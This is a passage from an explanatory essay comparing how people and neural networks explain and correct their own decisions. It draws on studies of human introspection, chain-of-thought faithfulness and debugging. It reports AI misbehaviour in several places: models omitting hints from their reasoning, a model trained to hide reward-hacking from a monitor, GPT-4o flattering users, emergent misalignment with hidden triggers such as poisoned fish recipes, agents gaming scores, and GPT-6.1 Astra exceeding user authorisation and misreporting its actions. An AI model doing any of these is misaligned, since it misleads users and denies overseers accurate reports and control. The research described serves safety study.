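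Gazzaniga attributed such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of behaviour after the fact. The experiment is unusually clear because the researchers had caused the left hand to pick the shovel, so they knew the real reason. It is good evidence that a brain can invent a reason without any sense of inventing it. But the evidence is weak on how often intact brains do so, because researchers have studied only a small number of these patients, all of whom had a surgical cut between the hemispheres.

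### Evidence that people know what they are weighing

In their critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argue that psychologists have greatly exaggerated how little people know about their decisions. They object that the shoppers in the stocking study were probably not responding to position. People tend to inspect a row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before, and prefers the later pair whenever it is no worse, she will end up with the right-most of four identical pairs. She would then be correct to say that she chose on quality and that position did not influence her. They compare her to someone who views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and picks the last. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

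This defence vindicates only the shopper's account of what she was looking for. She was still wrong to think that the last pair was better, and she did not mention the rule that led her to it. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks argues that the case is a poor test of introspection, because the stockings gave people no good reason to prefer any pair and so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe, with the causes that set it off.

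Professionals' judgements are a more realistic test. Newell and Shanks discuss a study of 13 stockbrokers, in which researchers estimated from each broker's selections how much weight he gave to each piece of information. The correlation between these estimates and the weights the brokers reported was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The brokers may have known more than this suggests, because such studies typically ask for a single set of ratings after a long run of judgements, when people have had time to forget or confuse what they did.

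Another study in the review used an easier test. General practitioners decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts. One showed the weights implied by the doctor's own decisions, and the others showed those of colleagues. The doctors picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own practice, and their own was among them 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. So the doctors had some insight into how they prescribed, but they failed to recognise their own policy about half the time. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), who agree with much of the review, warn against concluding from it that there are no unconscious influences.

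The strongest evidence for human self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with weights they calculated from the choices.

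A small example shows how the calculation works. Suppose that Anna gives the size of a home a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A is very large with a poor kitchen, and scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for kitchen. Home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their values to Anna are:

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.695

B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

Anna takes home A. A researcher who sees only her 100 choices can search for the weights that best reproduce them, then compare those weights with the ones she reports. Many people simplify, for example by considering only the attribute most important to them, so Morris and colleagues also fitted models of several common shortcuts.

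The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists were given a description of the home studies, they predicted an average of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

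Morris and colleagues also tested the claim that people explain themselves no better than an onlooker could. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid this observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but participants' own reports accounted for twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes, and five times as much for films. The participants therefore had information that the observers lacked, most likely from direct introspection, although memories of similar choices may also have contributed.

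People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified their overall method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as good at introspection were no more accurate than others. The conditions also favoured self-knowledge, because the attributes were set out in a table, little was at stake, and participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing.

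These findings are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's from 1977. Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people had in front of them and regarded as reasons, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would count as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A manager may know that she values experience more than qualifications in job applicants, yet not know that she rates an applicant higher after a run of poor ones. Her explanation of her decisions is reliable enough for a colleague to learn what she is looking for, but much less useful for finding her biases.

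### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues, whose study of Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the Dallas and rhyming examples, also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. When the model was given 36 + 59 and answered 95, the attribution graph showed two main parallel routes. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and something like a memorised addition table to determine that the answer ends in 5. Neither route is sufficient alone, but together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

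When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contained nothing like it.

The mismatch probably comes from how the model learned the two skills. Training on text rewarded it for completing sums correctly, and it developed a method that suits a network, which can do several things at once. Training also rewarded it for predicting how people explain sums, and people describe carrying the one. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the calculation. This looks much like the process Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, in which an explanation comes from common knowledge of what usually causes such an answer.

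In this case, a person would probably do better. Morris and colleagues give the steps of mental arithmetic as an example of something people consciously experience and can report. Someone who has just carried a 1 in her head usually knows that she did, but if asked how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, she can only say that she remembers it. The case concerns one kind of sum in one small model, so it shows only that a model's correct answer and its sensible explanation can come from different processes.

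### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the text to reach its answer. If it writes "carry the 1", the next step can depend on that line. But the model also does a lot of computation between one word and the next, and it doesn't have to write any of that down.

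Lindsey and colleagues found an example of misleading reasoning in Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate such a cosine on its own, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by five. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value that would fit. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

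In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested how common such omissions are. They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the researchers inferred that the hint had caused the switch, after allowing for switches that happen by chance. They then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

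The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not simply leaving it out to be brief. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions where following the hint earned a reward even though the answer was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

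These are difficult tests of written reasoning, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied tasks too difficult for a model to complete without writing down its steps, and found that the text was much more likely to reveal what the model was doing. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may therefore catch a complicated plan to break into a computer but miss a slight preference for the answer the user seems to want.

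Developers can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The trained model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. People also learn to leave things out of their explanations when honesty gets them into trouble, but a developer can train this habit into every copy of a model at once.

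### Asking a model about a concept planted in its activity

A model might describe its own state correctly just because it has read many descriptions of how models work or can see its earlier answers. To rule out these explanations, Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal activity to represent something that appeared nowhere in the conversation (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2025).

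He first recorded the activity that a concept, such as shouting, produces in one layer, and subtracted the activity typical of other concepts. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. Then, in a conversation unrelated to the concept, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the direction to its activity. A correct answer had to name the concept and report the injection before the model had written anything related to it, so that the model could not infer the answer from its own words.

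Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the researcher injected the concept at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The model failed to detect injections that were too weak and produced confused text when they were too strong. Even in successful trials, the researcher could confirm only that the model had named the right concept. Its remarks about how the thought felt may have been embellishment.

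Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He made a model appear to have answered a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", by writing that word into its side of the conversation. When he asked whether the model had meant to say the word, it usually apologised and called it an accident. He then repeated the test, this time adding the concept of bread to the model's activity before the word appeared. The model was then more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it.

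The model had evidently used some record of its earlier activity before it accepted or disowned the word. This is evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal state, as well as on what people usually say. Johansson's participants usually accepted the switched photograph, even though nobody had altered their memories. That doesn't mean the model is better at introspection in general, because "bread" was an absurd answer to the question, whereas both photographs in a pair were possible choices.

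### GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

Written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI wrote in its system card that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to another passage of the card, quoted in the LessWrong article *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company measured how much incriminating information Astra's reasoning contained when the model misbehaved, both under ordinary conditions and when OpenAI gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

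A model's written reasoning can be accurate and still hard to monitor, because a monitor cannot find a motive that the reasoning leaves out. OpenAI adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better on average while its lapses become harder to detect.

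Some outside experts worry more about Astra's design, a looped Transformer that can pass activity through the same layers several times before it produces the next word. This lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts whom Fortune (2026) consulted feared that other companies would extend the technique until no reasoning was legible, though they did not claim that the loops necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

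So no single figure for how well models explain themselves can be used to compare them with people. The value of a model's explanations may rise or fall within months as developers change its architecture and training, while human introspection, though perhaps mediocre, was much the same in 2025 as in 1977.

### Putting the same question to people and models

The accuracy figures above are hard to compare because the studies asked about different things. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison possible in *Self-Interpretability* by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a test much like the one Morris and colleagues gave people. Adam Morris worked on both studies.

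The researchers invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Every decision involved five attributes, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth might prefer low ceilings or dislike natural light, so a model could not guess his weights from common sense about what home-buyers want. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 50 of each character's choices without showing them the weights. Afterwards, they asked the models to make new choices as each character and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They did this in separate conversations so that a model could not look back at its choices when reporting the weights.

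| Who reported the weights | Kind of choice | Correlation with the weights fitted to the choices |
|---|---|---|
| People (Morris and colleagues) | Homes, two studies | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| People (Morris and colleagues) | Films | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o (Plunkett and colleagues) | 100 kinds of decision | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Plunkett and colleagues) | 100 kinds of decision | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o after training in self-report | 50 kinds left out of that training, in two rounds | 0.74 |
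| GPT-4o-mini after training in self-report | 50 kinds left out of that training, in two rounds | 0.75 |

The models reported their preferences about as accurately as people choosing films and clearly less accurately than people choosing homes. The figures for people are averages of each person's own correlation, while those for the models cover all the attributes together, so small differences mean little. People also reported their own preferences straight after using them, whereas the models reported preferences they had recently learned through fine-tuning. When the researchers asked the original models, which had never learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models must have learned something about their new preferences that they could put into words.

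The last two rows show the effect of training. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers had not installed. Morris and colleagues suggest that people might likewise improve by learning to attend to their own thinking, but have not tested this. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. The fine-tuning that changed the models' choices may also have taught them to describe themselves accordingly.

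The word-pair study and the hint study are the closest pair of results on influences that a decision-maker would rather not count as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's students almost never volunteered that a memorised word had affected them, while the models in the hint study mentioned the hint in 25 and 39 per cent of cases. The models may not have been more candid, because a note that a professor favours answer A is a much more obvious influence than the word "moon", and nobody has run the hint study on people in the same form.

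These results don't support the claim that people, unlike networks, can give their reasons. People are better than models at reporting deliberate steps, such as carrying a 1 in addition, and current evidence suggests they are at least as good as models at reporting what they weigh in a choice. Both regularly leave out influences that they would not cite as reasons, and both can sound equally sure of themselves when they are wrong.

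Models and people differ much more in how far anyone can check what they say. In the study of homes and films, Morris and colleagues judged the accuracy of people's accounts against a statistical model of each person's choices. That model may be wrong, and they acknowledge that it cannot capture every way people choose. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could be certain that P.S. was wrong only because surgery had separated the half of his brain that saw the snow from the half that spoke.

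Researchers can install a preference in a model and check whether the model reports it, as Plunkett and colleagues did. They can also compare an explanation with the calculation, as in the addition case, or change what a model reports and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, as Gurnee and colleagues did with line lengths. Checks against the mechanism require expert work on each case and miss whatever the tools cannot detect. They also require access to the weights, which OpenAI does not publish for Astra.

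## Finding and correcting faults in networks and in people

People often want to understand a decision so that they can correct whatever produced it. Debugging takes four steps: reproducing the fault, finding its cause, correcting it, and checking that nothing else has broken. The pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which predicted that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, is a good first case because its developers had both readable models and neural networks trained on hospital records.

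### How a readable model exposed the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one set of records the networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

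Another model in the project was less accurate but learned explicit rules, so anyone could read the asthma rule it produced. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the treatment that produced the pattern.

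The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the same thing, although nobody could see it in the weights. They knew of ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the records or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that they could change by hand.

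Opacity therefore did little to stop the team from correcting the asthma fault once they knew about it, but it made unsuspected faults harder to find.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a better kind of readable model, which adds up separate contributions to the risk:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one item in the record, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of items. The model has 56 of these terms, few enough for a doctor to look through them all.

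Suppose the baseline risk is 10 per cent, which is −2.2 in log-odds, and the term for asthma is −0.5. An otherwise average patient with asthma has log-odds of −2.7, a risk of about 6 per cent. If a doctor changes the asthma term to +0.5 and leaves every other term as it was, the patient's log-odds become −1.7, a risk of about 15 per cent.

The new model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these records, and the asthma pattern was visible in it. It also revealed two patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. The earlier team also had readable models, so readability alone was not enough to expose these patterns, and someone still had to examine and question each term.

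Editing one term may not remove the whole pattern, either. People with asthma often wheeze, so if the term for wheezing has absorbed part of the effect, the model will still underestimate their risk. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what people use the model for. In the slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual treatment, but wrong for a doctor who is deciding on the treatment.

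### The same fault in a program, a network and a doctor

Suppose a programmer writes a risk calculator by hand and includes a line that wrongly subtracts a point for asthma. A tester can reproduce the fault by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. The programmer finds the line by searching the code for "asthma" and deletes it. To check the correction, she reruns the program's tests and looks for other parts of the code that use the score.

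The tester can reproduce a fault in a network as easily as one in the hand-written program. Nobody can search the weights for "asthma", so the team looks for the cause in the training records, and corrects the fault by changing the records and retraining. Checking the correction is harder, because retraining may change every weight and therefore every prediction. The team can compare thousands of predictions before and after, but the comparison does not show which ones should have stayed the same.

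Suppose that Elena, a doctor, has always worked in a hospital that puts every asthmatic patient with pneumonia in intensive care. Nearly all of them recover, so she has come to believe that asthma is a good sign. A colleague can give her two written cases that differ only in asthma, but she may guess the purpose of the test, and she cannot forget the first case while she reads the second. The colleague can instead find the cause by asking her, because she regards asthma as a reason for her judgement, and the study of homes and films found that people report such reasons fairly well.

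A colleague may be able to correct Elena with one sentence: "They recover because we put them in intensive care." She can then apply the same reasoning to patients with chest pain, even if nobody has mentioned them. Deleting the line about asthma from the program doesn't change its predictions for those patients. But her colleague cannot test her on ten thousand cases to check that the correction has worked, or be sure that she won't return to the old belief on a busy night.

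### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

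OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. By the Sunday after the release, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI never fully established the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI did not report testing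 it by removing one change at a time.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, likened the account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The company also used the remedy that engineers use in an outage, which is to restore the last version that worked and look for the cause afterwards. It therefore reproduced the fault and removed it without finishing the search for its cause. Restoring the old version carried little risk of new faults because people had already used it for some time.

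OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the good results and released the update.

### How insecure code led to praise for Nazis

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The answers contained security holes that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers asked about other things, the model praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the examples.

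The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues or promotes things that its developers and users do not want, and here the misalignment spread far beyond the task used in training. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally. In the original tests, models trained on the insecure answers also behaved normally if the training requests included the explanation that a teacher needed them for a class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that, among the models tested, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

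A programmer who adds a security hole to a booking program does not expect it to affect anything outside that program. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code can also change its answers on unrelated subjects such as history, is an extreme example of Norvig's complaint that everything affects everything.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice. The researchers ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after the harmful training, and used a sparse autoencoder, the feature-finding tool described earlier, to see which features had become more active. They picked the 1,000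 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model recommend crimes in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed much of their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Training on bad answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits.

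The researchers changed the feature in both directions and the behaviour changed with it, which is much better evidence of a cause than OpenAI had for the flattery. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also found features of this kind in four models with published weights, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Adding a single feature to a normal model made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and other interventions on single features brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

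Wang and colleagues corrected the model trained on insecure code with surprisingly little data. After they fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although it had nothing to do with programming. Neither repair used the toxic persona feature, so correcting the fault did not depend on having found its cause.

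The last step, retraining, was less successful. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its retraining had removed the broader misbehaviour more thoroughly than the original fault of writing insecure code. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour looked like, could elicit it with simple questions, and were comparing two versions of a model that differed by one short round of training.

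### Why a clean test does not prove a repair

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair with far more data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its reply as a string of text in Python, which made the conversation look a little like the insecure code it was first fine-tuned on. Misaligned answers became about ten times as common, though they were still only 0.41 per cent of the total.

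The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one round of training, as might happen if faulty data got into a developer's dataset. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions but to 22.3 per cent of those that asked for Python.

Another of their models was trained on recipes, a fifth of which contained poison, and all the poisoned recipes were for fish. The model behaved normally when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time when he said he was bored on a fishing trip. Nobody would think to test a cookery assistant by mentioning a fishing trip unless they already knew about the poisoned fish recipes.

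A test can miss a fault by chance. If a fault appears in one answer out of 1,000, a test of 800 answers has a 45 per cent chance of finding nothing (0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Testing more answers reduces that chance, but it does not help if the fault appears only in situations that the test leaves out, as with the fishing trip.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The programmer who deletes a line about asthma can supplement her tests by reading the rest of the program. Someone who repairs a network has little besides the tests, though interpretability tools sometimes find what the tests miss. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in their tests, but the toxic persona feature was already distinctly more active.

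Correcting a model can introduce faults even when the training examples are good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned four models on examples of good behaviour concerning privacy, safety or gender equality. The models then behaved worse on tests in the same area. After training on good examples about privacy, a small Llama model from Meta gave misaligned answers to 31.2 per cent of the privacy questions. The faults were mostly confined to the area of the training, so a general test could easily miss them.

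### Automating the repair

Finding a good correction usually takes a researcher many rounds of training and testing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents. They chose ten failures that already had public tests, among them deception, sycophancy, invented facts and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results, and each run lasted up to 48 hours.

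The researchers scored a method on each test by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests of the same failure. With three tests, this is the cube root of the product, so a method that closes 60%, 50% and 0% of the gaps scores zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by training the model for one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

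The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the top method also improved the model on another test that the agents had not seen, and the methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers had proposed methods for seven of the failures, and on these the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts while the people had to submit an idea without trying it.

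In terms of the four steps, the agents had a fault that the tests could reproduce, and they found a correction without having to look for the cause. They tried one training method after another and kept what worked. That may satisfy a developer, but the corrections were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. The final checks were broader than OpenAI's for the GPT-4o update, but Chen and colleagues accept that the methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure, and that the gains might be lost with extensive further training.

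A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported result. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry more generally that automated researchers might produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much of the work of making AI safe has no clear test. Chen and colleagues chose failures with good public tests partly to avoid this danger, so their success is little evidence that the same approach would work on faults that nobody has learned to measure.

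### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a successor to GPT-6 Astra that could handle longer tasks with less help. On 28 September, the company was reported to have shelved it. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

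The new model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up before finishing a hard task, a tendency OpenAI calls laziness. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its instructions. A model that has learned to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. But nobody has published evidence that this happened, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company has yet to investigate the cause.

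OpenAI has therefore reproduced the fault but has not explained or corrected it. The fourth step, checking an improved model for new faults, failed with GPT-4o but worked this time, because the company found some before the public did. The press accounts cover only what OpenAI chose to disclose and give no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model overstepped or how far it fell short of the standard.

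### Changing people's biases and habits

Psychologists have tried hard to correct racial bias in people. They often measure it with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words by pressing keys as fast as they can. If someone is quicker when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when black faces do, they have an implicit preference for white people. Researchers dispute how well the test predicts behavior, but they can use it to compare scores before and after an attempted correction.

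Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine quick interventions on 6,321 people in the second part of *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016). All nine immediately reduced the measured implicit preference, including a sham that was not supposed to work. None had any effect when people were tested again several hours to several days later, and people's stated racial preferences never changed. Improvement immediately after an intervention was therefore poor evidence that it had corrected the fault, as it was for the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested.

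Longer training may do better. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a trial in which 91 students either learned to treat bias as a habit to break or received no training. The trained group's implicit bias fell and was still lower eight weeks later. The training also made people more aware of their own bias and more concerned about it, and two larger trials confirmed those effects. However, *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* reports that other researchers have not reproduced the lasting fall in measured bias. A systematic review, *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, found no method reliable enough to recommend for practical use.

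Psychotherapy has a better record on a different kind of problem, depression. In a 2021 meta-analysis of therapy trials, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues counted patients as responding if their symptoms fell by at least half. About two months after the start, 41 per cent of patients in therapy had responded, compared with 17 per cent in usual care and 16 per cent on a waiting list. Therapy helps, but more than half of patients do not respond in that time, and some who do would have improved anyway. Therapies based on different theories of depression had similar response rates, which suggests that therapists can often correct the problem without agreeing on its cause.

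Airlines train pilots thoroughly, but they assume that even good pilots will sometimes forget things, so they also change procedures to make a lapse less harmful. In 1935, a prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber crashed because the crew had left the controls locked before take-off. Both pilots were highly experienced, so more training was not an obvious remedy. The army's test pilots wrote a checklist instead. In 1974, an Eastern Air Lines crew chatted about politics and used cars while approaching Charlotte in fog, lost track of their altitude and crashed, killing more than 70 people. American regulators later banned crews from holding conversations unrelated to the flight while below 10,000 feet, except in cruise.

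Checklists and alarms can limit the harm from a pilot's forgetfulness, but they don't make the pilot less forgetful. In 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 skipped a checklist at Detroit and took off without extending the flaps. The warning alarm had no power, and 156 people died. Developers can also limit the harm from a fault they haven't removed from a network, for example by making the network ask permission before it uses an outside tool. They still have to check that the network obeys, because GPT-6.1 Astra did not fully do so.

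### Starting again and being told

A developer can return a network to an earlier state, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and run it again. She can also try ten corrections on ten identical copies and discard nine. Nobody can return Elena to the day before she formed her belief about asthma, or erase the effects of one therapy on a depressed patient before trying another. People may also behave differently just because they know a researcher is measuring their bias.

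Mistaken beliefs are easier to correct in people than in networks. A nurse who learns that a drug's dose has changed can use the new dose from then on and work out that the chart on the wall is now wrong. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found in 2001 that people who saw the right answer to a general-knowledge question were especially likely to remember it if they had been confident of a wrong one. A chatbot can also use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but this does not change its weights. Telling people about a habit or bias does much less to correct it, as the bias studies found. The remaining options are slow training with uncertain results or a procedure that works around the problem.

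| Step | Ordinary software | Neural network | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Usually easy, but hard if the fault depends on timing | Exact and cheap for anyone with the weights, but easy to miss if the fault appears only in unusual contexts | Approximate, because people remember earlier tests and may guess their purpose |
| Find the cause | Engineers can often trace it to a line or module | Researchers found a feature behind emergent misalignment, but OpenAI had only suspected causes for GPT-4o's flattery and none yet for GPT-6.1 Astra's faults | Asking often works for a mistaken belief, but much less well for a bias or a habit |
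| Correct it | Edit the code or restore an earlier version | Retrain or restore an earlier version; agents can now search for training methods when good tests exist | Telling someone once may correct a belief; therapy and training help some people; procedures can contain what remains |
| Check for new faults | Run tests and read the code that depends on the change | Run very large tests, although retraining may have changed any behaviour and faults can hide behind unexpected triggers | Watch the person over weeks or years, with few tests and no identical copy for comparison |

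## Keeping networks and people up to date

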